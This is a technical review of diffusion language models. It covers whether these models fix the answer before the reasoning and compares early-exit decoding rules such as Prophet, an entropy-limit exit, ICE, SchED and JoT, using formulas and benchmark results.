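The share of LLaDA-8B runs with less than 10% backfill grows steadily with canvas length, from 4.1% to 20.7%, 42.9% and 57.3%. Typical backfill drops to 2% between 768 and 1,024 positions, as this share passes one half. That drop makes the change look more complete than it is, because on the longest canvas more than four runs in ten still write at least a tenth of the rationale after the answer.

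This seems to contradict the finding by Yu and colleagues that a longer canvas makes things worse, but the tasks are very different. A ReasonOrderQA response needs a few dozen tokens, so 256 positions is far too many, while a solution to a competition problem can easily need more than 256. Perhaps a canvas causes problems when it is either too long or too short for the response, but neither paper varied canvas length and response length separately.

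### Prompts and end-of-text tokens

On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B usually fixes its reasoning before its answer. Yeom and colleagues gave it 1,069 test questions with two prompts. Both asked it to finish with "The answer is" and a number, and one also told it to think step by step. The share of runs that fixed the answer first was 15.9% without the step-by-step instruction and 24.5% with it.

This result is odd because the instruction is supposed to make a model reason before it answers. The instruction didn't introduce reasoning that was otherwise missing, since 96.4% of the responses to the first 250 questions already contained reasoning without it, and adding it only raised the median length from 277 to 284 tokens. The cause is unknown. When Yeom and colleagues asked for just the answer instead, the response was only seven tokens long, so there was no rationale that the answer could come before.

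The handling of end-of-text tokens has a much larger effect. When Yeom and colleagues stopped suppressing these tokens on GSM8K, the answer-first share rose from 17% to 77%. But 90.8% of the responses then had essentially no text before the answer, so the 77% is based on only the 22 responses that still had a rationale.

Suppressing end-of-text tokens may also affect the comparison with Yu and colleagues, who don't list it among their settings. Their LLaDA scored about 55% on GSM8K, close to the 52.8% that Yeom and colleagues got without suppression and well below the 75.6% they got with it. If many of Yu and colleagues' runs filled the end of the canvas with end-of-text tokens first, part of the measured delay in exposing the answer was time spent on padding.

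### A slot reserved for the answer

Yeom and colleagues also ran a task in which the position of the answer is known from the start. They converted 640 GSM8K questions to multiple choice with four options. Before decoding began, they wrote "Reasoning:" onto the canvas, followed by 280 masked positions, then "Final answer:" and one mask for the letter.

With 281 positions to fill, LLaDA-8B fixed the answer letter 2% of the way through the run, at about step 6, and Dream-7B fixed it at 0.7%, or about step 2. On MATH-500, which had no answer slot, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer at 23% and Dream-7B at 42%.

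This fits the earlier finding that an "Answer:" suffix makes the correct answer rank first much sooner. The answer's format also matters, because it is one letter out of four. On the first few steps, almost any word could fill a given position in the middle of the rationale, so a letter can be the most confident prediction on the canvas without having a very high probability. The experiment changed the slot, the type of question and the length of the answer together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Running the same multiple-choice questions without a reserved slot would help separate their effects.

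### Training history and sampler settings

Dream-7B is the exception in the canvas-length table. It writes only 1% to 2% of its rationale after the answer at every canvas length, probably because it began as a left-to-right model. Experiments on order robustness support this explanation. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found an accuracy gap between the two layouts of 2% for LLaDA, 46% for Dream and 67% for Qwen. LLaDA-1.5 writes about as much of its rationale after the answer as LLaDA does.

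But Dream's order also depends on the sampling settings. By default, Dream uses a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens its probabilities, and discards the least likely tokens at each position. It then fills the position with the lowest entropy. In tests by He and colleagues, this gave a roughly left-to-right order, but the order reversed when they set the temperature to zero and kept all the tokens. On the GSM8K problem they traced, Dream then filled the canvas with end-of-text tokens from right to left, leaving only three tokens of a truncated answer at the start. Yu and colleagues also found that Dream's output was degenerate at a temperature of zero, so they used 0.1.

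Yeom and colleagues used a temperature of zero and suppressed end-of-text tokens, and Dream still committed its reasoning first. That suggests that the end-of-text tokens cause the reversal and that Dream tends to commit the text itself from left to right. This tendency is easy to override, since Dream committed the answer letter in the reserved slot even sooner than LLaDA did. Only three models have been compared, and they also differ in data and architecture, so nobody can yet say which part of their training is responsible.

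### Order imposed by blocks

With semi-autoregressive decoding, the answer comes late because the decoder must finish the earlier blocks first. Yeom and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 test with blocks of 32 tokens on a canvas of 512. The answer now committed at 0.949 of the run and the median rationale token at 0.476, and no run was answer-first. In a 512-step run, 0.949 is step 486, shortly after the last of the 16 blocks opens at step 481. The answer was in that block. A looser restriction, which lets the decoder commit only tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, gave almost the same answer timing, 0.960.

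These figures depend more on the answer's position on the canvas than on the model. If a response ended halfway along the canvas, the model would commit the answer about halfway through the run.

Sarkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule-Calibrated Commitment Order in Blockwise Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked out how much order the blocks create on their own. They take the rank correlation between the position of a token and the order in which it commits, which is 1 for strict left-to-right decoding. For N positions in blocks of size s, with one commitment per step, this correlation is

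$$\rho = \frac{N^2 - s^2}{N^2 - 1} + \frac{s^2 - 1}{N^2 - 1}\,\bar r$$

where r̄ is the average correlation inside the blocks. If the order inside each block is random, r̄ averages zero and only the first term remains. With 256 positions, that term is 0.9375 for blocks of 64 and 0.75 for blocks of 128. For the common block size of 32 the formula gives 0.984. Even a decoder that filled every block of 64 exactly backwards would score 0.875.

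Sarkar and colleagues applied the correction to LLaDA-8B on 500 maths and code prompts. The raw correlations were 0.984 with blocks of 64 and 0.915 with blocks of 128, while the averages within blocks were 0.751 and 0.660, respectively. LLaDA therefore tends to unmask tokens from left to right even where the block order doesn't force it to, though less strictly than the raw correlations suggest. It can still fix the answer before the reasoning, because the answer is only a few tokens out of hundreds and hardly affects the correlation.

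Larger models commonly write in blocks. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (Reda, Kamalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that writes in blocks of 16 tokens and finishes each block before it starts the next. As with iLLaDA, an answer at the end of a long solution has no position until the decoder has finished the earlier blocks.

Token order can still vary inside the final block, which usually contains the answer. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the generation order of the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.0 with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the number of token pairs that commit in reading order minus the number that commit in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Inside blocks, τ was above 0.8 for maths, reasoning and code. It dropped in the last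 block in every kind of task. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model writing the end-of-text token first and then filling in the text before it. A decoder that works this way could commit an answer before the last line or two of reasoning, but not before the whole rationale.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, from June 2026, is the best-documented large model that does not use small blocks. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it began as the left-to-right model Gemma 4 and has 25.2 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for each token. It generates text in 256-token canvases, taking about 12 steps for each, or about 20 tokens per step.

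DiffusionGemma has no masks, so the idea of commitment does not apply exactly. Its canvas starts filled with random tokens. At each step, according to Google's documentation, the sampler keeps the tokens with the lowest entropy and replaces the others with new random ones. A token kept at one step may still be replaced with a random one later. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report that the network also passes a vector for each position from one step to the next, containing a blend of its current predictions. An answer that the sampler has not yet accepted could therefore influence the reasoning.

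In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded the step at which DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each token, in 600 runs over six kinds of task. Kendall's τ between token position and acceptance step, corrected for ties, was 0.51 on GSM8K and between 0.43 and 0.60 for factual questions, code and open-ended writing. For JSON, a structured data format, it was −0.04. DiffusionGemma therefore tends to accept tokens from left to right on most tasks, but much less strongly than a block decoder would.

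Several things can distort such a measurement, and Asaria and colleagues ran into most of them:

- **End-of-text padding.** Their first calculation gave a τ of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. The sampler accepts the padding at the end of the canvas first, and there is a lot of it. The figure became positive for most tasks once they counted only real text.
- **Ties.** On GSM8K the sampler accepted about 26 tokens of text per step, and nobody can say which of them came first. In the JSON runs, 72% of all pairs of tokens arrived in the same step, so there was little order left to measure.
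- **Grouping.** When they grouped neighbouring tokens and compared the groups, the GSM8K figure rose from 0.59 with groups of 4 to 0.91 with groups of 64. Larger groups hide more of the disorder. An earlier version of their analysis used groups of 16 and concluded that the model works in blocks of that size, which they later withdrew.
- **Reversals.** The sampler took back an accepted token 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 runs had no reversals. Among those runs τ was 0.58 on GSM8K, so the reversals probably did not create the pattern.

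None of this shows whether DiffusionGemma fixes the answer before the reasoning. A τ of 0.51 over a whole response is compatible with either order, since one short answer contributes very few of the pairs used to compute it. Engels and colleagues report initial evidence of what they call non-chronological reasoning, in which later parts of the canvas can shape earlier ones, but their case studies don't show how often it happens. If the reasoning fills one canvas and the answer falls on the next, the reasoning is finished before the model starts generating the answer. The answer can be fixed first only if the response fits on one canvas, as many GSM8K solutions would.

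### Conditions that favour each order

Only the block schedule decides the order by itself. If the rationale fills earlier blocks and the answer is in a later one, the reasoning is fixed first, whatever the model or problem. The other factors only make one order more likely, and they apply when the answer and much of the rationale are open to unmasking at the same time.

In that situation, the answer tends to be fixed first if it is short and its position is clear early, either because a slot is reserved for it or because the model has already written the closing phrase. The answer also tends to be fixed first when the rationale is long and uncertain, since the model fills in uncertain tokens later. This describes LLaDA on hard MATH problems with a canvas of 512 tokens or less. The reasoning tends to be fixed first when the rationale is easy to predict and the answer is not, as in the typical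 GSM8K run, and also when the model was initialized from a left-to-right model, as Dream was.

The answer also tends to be fixed later when it is hard to separate from the work that leads to it. When LLaDA writes Python functions, the closest equivalent to a final answer is the value a function returns. Yeom and colleagues found that this value commits 95.7% of the way through the run, compared with 72.3% for the median token of the function body, and that it committed first in only 10.3% of outputs. The maths runs used different end-of-text settings, so the exact numbers are not comparable.

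No study has yet varied canvas length, answer format and end-of-text handling together on one set of problems. Until one does, an answer-first rate such as 73.9% applies only to the model, benchmark and decoder configuration it was measured with, and changing any of the three could change the rate substantially.

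## How does the Prophet decoder decide when to stop?

Prophet ends a run once the model's top choices for the answer positions score far enough above its second choices. Li and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as their convergence measurements. Prophet can stop early because the network predicts the answer on every pass, even when blocks keep the decoder from committing that answer until the end. It wraps around an existing decoder and needs no extra training.

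### The confidence gap

For each position on the canvas, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{L(v)}}{\sum_u e^{L(u)}}$$

Here L(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The confidence gap at position i and step t is the difference between the two highest logits:

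$$g_{t,i} = L_{t,i}^{(1)} - L_{t,i}^{(2)}$$

The probabilities of the top two tokens have the same denominator, so a logit gap of g makes the first token e^g times as probable as the second. This ratio is about 12 for a gap of 2.5, 148 for a gap of 5.0 and 1,800 for a gap of 7.5.

The gap measures only the top candidate's lead over the second. Probabilities of 0.61 and 0.05 also give a gap of 2.5, although tokens other than the top candidate hold 39% of the probability.

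Prophet averages the gap over the answer region, so a large gap at one position can offset a small one at another. If three answer tokens have gaps of 11.0, 11.0 and 0.5, the average is 7.5, which is high enough to stop at any point in the run. Yet the third token is only 1.6 times as probable as the next most probable token, and if it is a digit, getting it wrong makes the whole answer wrong.

### The stopping rule

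Let p be the share of the planned steps that the decoder has completed. Prophet stops when the average gap reaches a threshold τ that depends on p:

$$\tau(p) = \begin{cases} 7.5 & p < 0.33 \\ 5.0 & 0.33 \le p < 0.67 \\ 2.5 & p \ge 0.67 \end{cases}$$

Each denoising step then runs as follows:

1. The network reads the question and the canvas and returns logits for every position.
2. Prophet computes the gap at each position in the answer region and averages the gaps.
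3. If the average reaches the threshold, Prophet fills every remaining mask with its top token from this same pass and returns the result.
4. Otherwise the decoder commits its usual one or few tokens and goes on to the next step.

The check adds very little computation because it reuses logits the decoder already needs. When the decoder exits, it fills every position that is still blank, including any in the rationale.

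Suppose an answer has three tokens with gaps of 6.1, 8.0 and 5.4, which average 6.5. At 20% progress the threshold is 7.5, so decoding continues. At 40% the threshold is 5.0, so decoding would stop with the same gaps.

If the gaps stayed the same, Prophet would exit at the first check after the threshold dropped. In a run of 256 steps, that is the 86th pass, when the decoder has filled 85 positions. Prophet would then fill the remaining 170 or so at once, although the model was no more confident than it had been 20% of the way through the run.

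### Why the threshold falls

Li and colleagues treat stopping as a tradeoff between the computation that more steps require and the risk of a wrong answer. They give two reasons for lowering the threshold for stopping over time. Early predictions are noisy and have the most room to improve, so stopping then is risky. Later, predictions have stabilised and there is less computation left to save.

The second reason is doubtful. Accepting the current answer could save much more work with 230 steps left than with 20, which is an argument for requiring *more* confidence late in the run. The case for a falling threshold therefore depends on the risk being lower by then. A gap of 3 is probably more trustworthy late in the run than at the start, because fewer tokens remain that could change the prediction. Prophet also has fewer blanks to fill in one pass.

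The exact shape of the schedule seems to matter little. On GSM8K, Li and colleagues compared a three-stage schedule of 8.0, 5.0 and 3.5 with a linear schedule over the same range, τ(p) = 8.0 − 4.5p. The staged schedule scored 77.9% with an average of 160 steps, and the linear one scored 77.4% with 154.

The linear threshold is looser than the staged one during the first third of a run and at least as strict afterwards, except briefly near the second stage change. Since the linear threshold finished sooner on average, it must have stopped some runs in the first third. So on some problems, the answer region reached an average gap of at least 6.5 within about the first 85 steps.

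### Finding the answer region

The positions Prophet monitors must be set before the model generates any text. Li and colleagues set them using the suffix from their convergence measurements, here worded "The answer is" and followed by a few masks for the result. Prophet monitors the positions after that phrase on GSM8K, and the single position that will hold the letter on multiple-choice questions.

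For code, the region is the entire function body, which starts at a code-block marker already on the canvas. The answer is most of the output, so the average covers far more positions.

The full-length runs used the same phrase, so the comparison between Prophet and full decoding is fair in that respect. But choosing the size of the region requires knowing the task, because a GSM8K answer is a short number and a competition answer could be a long expression. If the region is too long for the answer, the average would also include the end-of-text tokens that fill the remaining space, and a model can predict those with very high confidence. Li and colleagues suggest locating the answer again at each step for such tasks, but did not build this into Prophet.

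Essays and summaries have no answer region at all, which is why Li and colleagues leave open-ended writing out of their claims.

### The settings differ by task

The thresholds of 7.5, 5.0 and 2.5 are the usual ones, but Li and colleagues did not use them everywhere.

| Tasks | Canvas length and steps | Block length | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six multiple-choice benchmarks | 64 | 16 | 7.5 / 5.0 / 2.5 |
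| GSM8K and GPQA | 256 | 32 | 8.0 / 5.0 / 3.5 |
| HumanEval and MBPP (code) | 512 | 32 | 7.5 / 5.0 / 4.5 |
| Countdown | 32 | 32 | 7.5 / 5.0 / 2.5 |
| Sudoku | 24 | 24 | 7.5 / 5.0 / 2.5 |

Prophet's developers chose the thresholds after a light sweep on a small GSM8K validation set, and say the confidence gap works across tasks without sensitive tuning. Still, the longer tasks have stricter final thresholds. In the last third of a run, a code answer needs an average gap of 4.5, which corresponds to the top token being about 90 times as likely as the second, compared with about 12 times for a multiple-choice letter.

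*Just on Time* (2026), which compares several early-stopping methods, does not keep this distinction and takes 7.5, 5.0 and 2.5 as Prophet's recommended setting for both LLaDA and Dream.

### Results on LLaDA and Dream

In the first version of the paper, Prophet roughly halved the number of steps on most benchmarks and changed most scores by less than a point. Each cell gives the score with full decoding, the score with Prophet, and the factor by which Prophet reduced the steps.

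| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1 / 54.0 (2.34×) | 67.6 / 66.1 (2.47×) |
| ARC-C (school science) | 83.2 / 83.5 (1.88×) | 88.1 / 87.9 (2.61×) |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 68.7 / 70.9 (2.14×) | 81.2 / 81.9 (2.55×) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 34.4 / 46.1 (2.31×) | 55.6 / 53.2 (1.83×) |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 73.8 / 70.5 (1.71×) | 62.5 / 62.0 (1.45×) |
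| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.9 / 81.9 (1.98×) | 86.1 / 86.6 (2.29×) |
| GSM8K | 77.1 / 76.8 (1.69×) | 75.3 / 74.9 (1.76×) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.2 / 25.7 (1.82×) | 27.0 / 26.6 (1.66×) |
| Sudoku | 35.0 / 38.0 (2.46×) | 89.0 / 89.0 (3.40×) |
| Countdown | 15.3 / 15.3 (2.67×) | 14.6 / 14.6 (2.37×) |

A later version reports 77.9% for LLaDA on GSM8K, slightly above full decoding, with 1.63 times fewer steps. It also adds results on code, where the reduction is much smaller, at 1.20 times for LLaDA on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems.

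The largest losses are 3.3 points for LLaDA on WinoGrande and 2.4 points for Dream on TruthfulQA. The largest change is a gain of 11.7 points for LLaDA on TruthfulQA, which is too much to credit to better knowledge, since the network is the same. Li and colleagues score the answer they extract from the generated text, and note that the model sometimes fails to give one in the required format. Stopping early may have prevented some of those failures.

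The Prophet paper suggests that, on HellaSwag, Prophet stops before later steps can make a correct prediction wrong. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that correct answers often appear and then disappear.

The headline 3.4-fold reduction in steps comes from Sudoku, which has the shortest canvas. Dream needed about 7 steps there instead of 24, a saving of 17. On GSM8K the factor is only about half as large, but Prophet saves LLaDA nearly 100 steps per problem.

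Some of the GSM8K saving may come from padding. After 160 steps, a decoder that fills one position per step has completed five of its eight blocks. LLaDA's full solution to the fibre problem is about 110 words and symbols long and might fit in those five blocks. On a problem like that, Prophet would mostly be skipping steps that only add padding. A useful comparison would be a decoder that stops when the rationale is complete.

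### Would a smaller step budget do as well?

The simplest way to save steps is to plan fewer of them and fill more positions in each. Li and colleagues compared Prophet with this approach, using LLaDA with half the usual number of steps.

| Benchmark | Full budget | Half budget | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.1 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| GPQA | 25.2 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| HellaSwag | 68.7 | 70.5 | 70.9 |

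Prophet scores higher than decoding with half the steps in each comparison, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. On GSM8K, Prophet scored 0.6 points higher but used about 151 steps, compared with 128. On HellaSwag, where the two used almost the same number of steps, it scored 0.4 points higher.

The apparent advantage on GPQA is weak evidence that a method preserves ability, because LLaDA shows almost none on this test. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and LLaDA with its full budget does no better than that. The 4-point drop may reflect answers in the wrong format rather than lost reasoning.

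The block length of the underlying decoder has a much larger effect. Going from blocks of 32 to blocks of 128 more than halved LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K. Prophet cannot recover this lost accuracy, because any token the decoder committed before the exit stays on the canvas. Short blocks also help Prophet by keeping the answer region masked until late in the run, so the gaps there are measured on a prediction the model can still revise.

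### Combining Prophet with other speedups

Fast-dLLM, an existing decoder, saves time by filling every position whose confidence passes a threshold and by reusing stored hidden states so that each pass processes only the active block. Adding Prophet raised its speedup from 6.82 to 7.66 times. The combined decoder has to process the answer positions along with the active block so that Prophet has fresh logits to check.

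Adding Prophet to Fast-dLLM gives an extra gain of about 12%, far less than the 63% Prophet achieved on its own on GSM8K. Fast-dLLM has already removed many of the steps Prophet would have skipped.

Using Prophet on a model distilled with SDTT (self-distillation through time) raised the step reduction on GSM8K from 1.63× to 3.21×. SDTT trains a model to do in one step what previously took it several. Li and colleagues call this result preliminary. In their view, distillation shortens the work of writing the rationale, while Prophet removes steps after the answer has converged.

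*Improving the Throughput of Diffusion-based Large Language Models* (2025) adds Prophet to CadLLM, a decoder that already adjusts its number of steps to the model's confidence. On GSM8K, this raised throughput from about 122 to 144.5 tokens per second but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 75.3%, so CadLLM leaves Prophet off by default.

### When other groups ran Prophet

Other groups have seen Prophet lose far more accuracy than Li and colleagues reported, mostly but not only on longer answers. *Commit Locally, Exit Globally* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Prophet with its published thresholds on a single graphics card, using 200 MMLU questions, 100 GSM8K problems and the 164 HumanEval problems.

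| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, full / Prophet | Steps used | Step reduction | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaDA | 64.0 / 62.5 | 8.2 of 64 | 7.8× | 6.65× |
| MMLU, Dream | 71.5 / 71.5 | 14.9 of 64 | 4.3× | 3.89× |
| GSM8K, LLaDA | 66.0 / 38.0 | 185.0 of 256 | 1.4× | 1.19× |
| GSM8K, Dream | 85.0 / 16.0 | 76.1 of 256 | 3.4× | 3.16× |
| HumanEval, LLaDA | 40.2 / 3.0 | 124.0 of 384 | 3.1× | 2.24× |
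| HumanEval, Dream | 45.1 / 0.6 | 29.3 of 384 | 13.1× | 9.94× |

With only 100 problems, a GSM8K score could easily be off by several points, but not by 28 or 69, so the collapse is real in this setup. However, Lee and colleagues were testing their own rival method, and they defined the answer regions themselves.

The timing of the exits suggests their Prophet monitored different positions from the original. On HumanEval with LLaDA, it stopped about a third of the way through, while the original ran for about five-sixths of its steps, based on its 1.20-fold reduction. On GSM8K, it stopped later than the original, at 185 steps instead of 160, and still lost 28 points. A looser threshold alone would not produce that pattern. It could arise if the monitored positions did not hold the answer, or if the answer had no reserved slot and ended up in the text that Prophet filled in at the exit.

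Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar failures on the instruction-tuned Dream, again while testing a rival method, in *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*. Prophet's average score over ten benchmarks fell from 58.2 to 41.2. Its news summarization score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, fell from 24.4 to 2.8 when it used 31 times fewer steps. Its English-to-French translation score fell from 55.8 to 20.2 on a similar scale. Scores also dropped sharply on two multiple-choice benchmarks, from 79.9 to 26.7 on HellaSwag and from 85.8 to 72.6 on WinoGrande, while MMLU lost about 2 points. On the base version of Dream, Prophet did no harm but saved only about 7% of the steps.

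Mohamed and colleagues attribute the failures on long texts to the small fixed region. A few positions can look certain while the rest of the text is still unresolved, and the rule then ends the whole run. Li and colleagues do not claim that Prophet works for summaries and translations, so these results confirm a stated limit. The losses on GSM8K, HumanEval, HellaSwag and WinoGrande are more serious, because the original paper includes all four.

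### Steps are not seconds

Li and colleagues measure speed in steps, as does *Just on Time*. Step counts leave out the time taken by the checks and by everything else the software does. In every row of the table from Lee and colleagues, the measured speedup is smaller than the step reduction. For LLaDA on HumanEval, the speedup is 2.24 times and the step reduction is 3.1 times. With CadLLM, Prophet removed 19% of the network passes but only 15% of the running time. Step counts are still a reasonable guide to which runs get faster, but the actual gain will probably be somewhat smaller.

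### The text filled in at the exit

When Prophet stops, the network fills all the remaining positions in a single pass. It predicts each token independently, so neighbouring words can repeat or clash, and no later step can correct these errors. Stopping at step 160 on GSM8K leaves about 96 positions to fill this way.

Li and colleagues accept that the rationale may keep "some noise", but say they saw no significant loss of fluency or grammar. GSM8K and the multiple-choice benchmarks cannot test this because they score only the final answer, so a garbled calculation above a correct number would count as a success. The words filled in at the exit also could not have helped produce that number, because the model predicted both in the same pass.

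Code has no such separation. The filled-in text is part of the program, and one wrong token can stop it from running. That helps explain why Li and colleagues set a stricter final threshold for code, and why accuracy fell almost to zero when Lee and colleagues' runs stopped much earlier.

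## What other early-exit rules exist, and how do they compare?

Prophet stops the whole run when the average margin between the top answer tokens and their alternatives is large enough. Decoders from August 2025 to February 2026 vary this rule by measuring confidence differently, checking other parts of the canvas, or stopping work on individual tokens. They also differ in whether they leave the unfinished rationale blank, fill it in at once, or continue writing it.

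### An entropy limit on a marked answer

Horvitz and colleagues write a template onto the canvas before decoding. The template consists of masks for the reasoning, the phrase "The answer is" with an opening bracket, and ten masks for the answer. The decoder works through the reasoning in blocks of 32.

At each step, the decoder computes the entropy of the model's prediction at every answer position. For position j it is

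$$H(a_j) = -\sum_v p(a_j = v)\,\ln p(a_j = v)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. If the top token has 99% and a single rival has the rest, it is about 0.06.

The exit decision should depend on the joint entropy H(a), the uncertainty about the whole answer. The network does not return this, because it predicts each position separately. But the separate entropies always add up to at least as much:

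$$\sum_j H(a_j) - H(a) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j p(a_j)\Big) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, between the model's joint distribution and one in which the answer tokens are independent. It is never negative, so the sum of the token entropies never understates the model's uncertainty. When the sum overstates it, the decoder runs longer than it needs to. For example, if the answer is equally likely to be 18 or 24, each digit has an entropy of 0.69 and the sum is 1.39, but the joint entropy is only 0.69 because the first digit determines the second.

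The decoder exits when the summed entropy of the answer positions falls below a limit γ. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the unused answer positions add almost nothing. If the answer's two tokens have entropies of 0.04 and 0.05, the sum is about 0.09 and decoding stops. With entropies of 0.04 and 0.07, the sum would be about 0.11 and decoding would continue.

Adding the tokens' entropies is stricter than averaging their logit gaps. The answer with logit gaps of 11.0, 11.0 and 0.5 would pass Prophet's strictest threshold but fail this rule, because its third token has an entropy of about 0.66 even if only two candidates are plausible.

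After the exit, the decoder fills in the answer over several steps, so that each answer token can depend on those already written. The rest of the rationale stays masked. In one GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, the output with a limit of 0.5 was an introductory sentence, part of the first step, a run of masks and the correct answer, 18. With a limit of 0.7, the output had only the words "To determine" before the masks, and the answer was still 18. When Horvitz and colleagues forced an answer with no reasoning, LLaDA gave 14.

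### What the entropy exit saves

The table compares accuracy with the template alone and with the exit added, when the decoder otherwise fills one position per step.

| Model and benchmark | Limit γ | No exit | With exit | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 0.1 | 79.4% | 78.6% | 1.3× |
| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 0.3 | 33.4% | 31.9% | 1.2× |
| Dream, GSM8K | 0.7 | 79.8% | 76.7% | 1.1× |
| Dream, MATH-500 | 0.7 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 1.0× |

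LLaDA scored 76.6% on GSM8K without the template, so the template raised accuracy by more than the early exit lowered it. Even with a much looser limit, Dream saved little or nothing and lost 2 to 3 points. Horvitz and colleagues suspect this is because Dream began as a left-to-right model, which fits its tendency to commit the reasoning before the answer.

Fine-tuning has a large effect on early exits. The base version of LLaDA almost never became certain early, and even a limit of 1.0 gave a speedup of only 1.01 times. Horvitz and colleagues then fine-tuned one version on GSM8K solutions with human-written rationales and another on solutions with rationales the model had generated from a supplied answer. Both versions could exit early, but the one trained on human rationales lost more accuracy, falling from 64.6% to 58.9% at a speedup of 1.4 times, while the other fell from 66.1% to 64.7%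 at 1.5 times. The cause of this difference is unknown.

The exit also worked with DreamOn, a model that can shorten its canvas during decoding. The average time per GSM8K problem fell from 10.3 to 6.5 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 66.0%.

### Leaving the thinking section early

*Thinking Inside the Mask* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a similar method called ICE. ICE divides the canvas into a thinking section, with a template for each reasoning step, and an answer section. At first, the decoder fills only the thinking section. At each decoding step, it averages the top probabilities at the masked answer positions. Once that average reaches a threshold, or the decoding steps run out, it fills the whole answer in a single pass.

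As with Prophet, one doubtful token can go unnoticed in this average.

Jin and colleagues report results for a fast setting and an accurate one. On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B had a baseline accuracy of 46.6%. It scored 46.0% with a 4.12-fold speedup in the fast setting, and 63.8% with a 1.67-fold speedup in the accurate one. On MATH, its baseline was 23.9%, and it scored 23.7% with a 1.67-fold speedup in the fast setting and 26.9% with a 1.13-fold speedup in the accurate one. LLaDA-1.5 showed a similar pattern.

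Almost none of the 17-point gain on GSM8K came from exiting early. Dividing the canvas raised accuracy from 46.6% to 56.0%, and the step templates raised it to 64.4%. Adding the exit then lowered it to 63.8%, though for LLaDA-1.5 the exit added 3 points. The 46.6% baseline is far below the 77.1% that Li and colleagues measured with the same model and canvas length, so the templates may partly be compensating for a poor setup.

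ICE's largest speedups are on MMLU, at 133 times for LLaDA-8B and 277 times for LLaDA-1.5. They are so large mainly because ordinary decoding used 256 or 512 steps on each multiple-choice question, which the model could answer almost immediately. If every pass took equally long, ICE needed about two passes per question. That leaves almost no room for written reasoning, yet LLaDA-8B's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.8%.

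### A threshold that falls smoothly

Mohamed and colleagues kept Prophet's logit gap in their December 2025 method, SchED, but they average it over the entire response. SchED therefore needs no suffix and no marked answer region. Its threshold also falls gradually with progress p, where Prophet's drops twice. They tried three shapes:

$$\tau_{\text{linear}}(p) = \tau_{h} - (\tau_{h} - \tau_{l})\,p$$

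$$\tau_{\text{cosine}}(p) = \tau_{l} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_{h} - \tau_{l})(1 + \cos \pi p)$$

$$\tau_{\text{exp}}(p) = \tau_{l} + (\tau_{h} - \tau_{l})\,e^{-kp}$$

The upper value τ_h is 7.5, and the lower value τ_l is 2.5 in the cautious settings and 0 in the relaxed ones. With τ_l = 2.5, after a tenth of the run, the linear threshold is 7.0 and the exponential threshold is 6.6 with k = 2 or 3.5 with k = 16. When the average gap reaches the threshold, SchED fills every remaining mask at once, as Prophet does.

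On the instruction-tuned Dream, the cautious linear schedule lowered the average score over ten benchmarks only from 58.20 to 58.16, with an average speedup of 3.79 times. On GSM8K, the score went from 79.9% to 79.8% with a speedup of 2.08 times. The schedule also preserved the news summarization score, which had collapsed under Prophet, while taking 6.59 times fewer steps.

The average speedup depends heavily on GPQA, where the speedup was 16 times and Dream's accuracy was only about 30%, not far above guessing. Without GPQA, the average is about 2.4 times. The fastest schedule, with k = 16 and a lower value of 0, cut Dream's GSM8K accuracy to 33.0%.

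SchED did much worse on LLaDA. With the cautious linear schedule, GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.8% to 39.1% in one version of the model and from 51.9% to 37.4% in the other. One is the base model and the other is instruction-tuned, but the paper's text and table captions label them in opposite ways. A smooth threshold over the whole response is therefore not enough to prevent early exits from reducing accuracy.

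On the base version of Dream, the cautious schedules gave average speedups of only 1.04 to 1.11 times. Mohamed and colleagues found that the entropy of the predictions falls faster in the instruction-tuned Dream than in the base version. Horvitz and colleagues saw the same contrast in LLaDA before and after fine-tuning. The speedup from an exit rule seems to depend at least as much on the model's training as on the rule.

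### Finishing one token at a time

*Just on Time* (February 2026) introduces JoT, which commits tokens at individual positions instead of ending the whole run. At every step, JoT checks each masked position and commits the top token if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough ratio. The base threshold is a ratio of 90 for Dream and 30 for LLaDA, equivalent to logit gaps of 4.5 and 3.4. Prophet uses the same measure, but JoT applies it to each position separately. Positions that fail stay masked unless the ordinary remasking strategy selects them. On LLaDA, JoT checks only the current block.

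The requirement is lower near visible text, because a token with known neighbours is easier to predict. For position i it is

$$\tau_i = \tau_{\max} - (\tau_{\max} - 1)\,\phi_i$$

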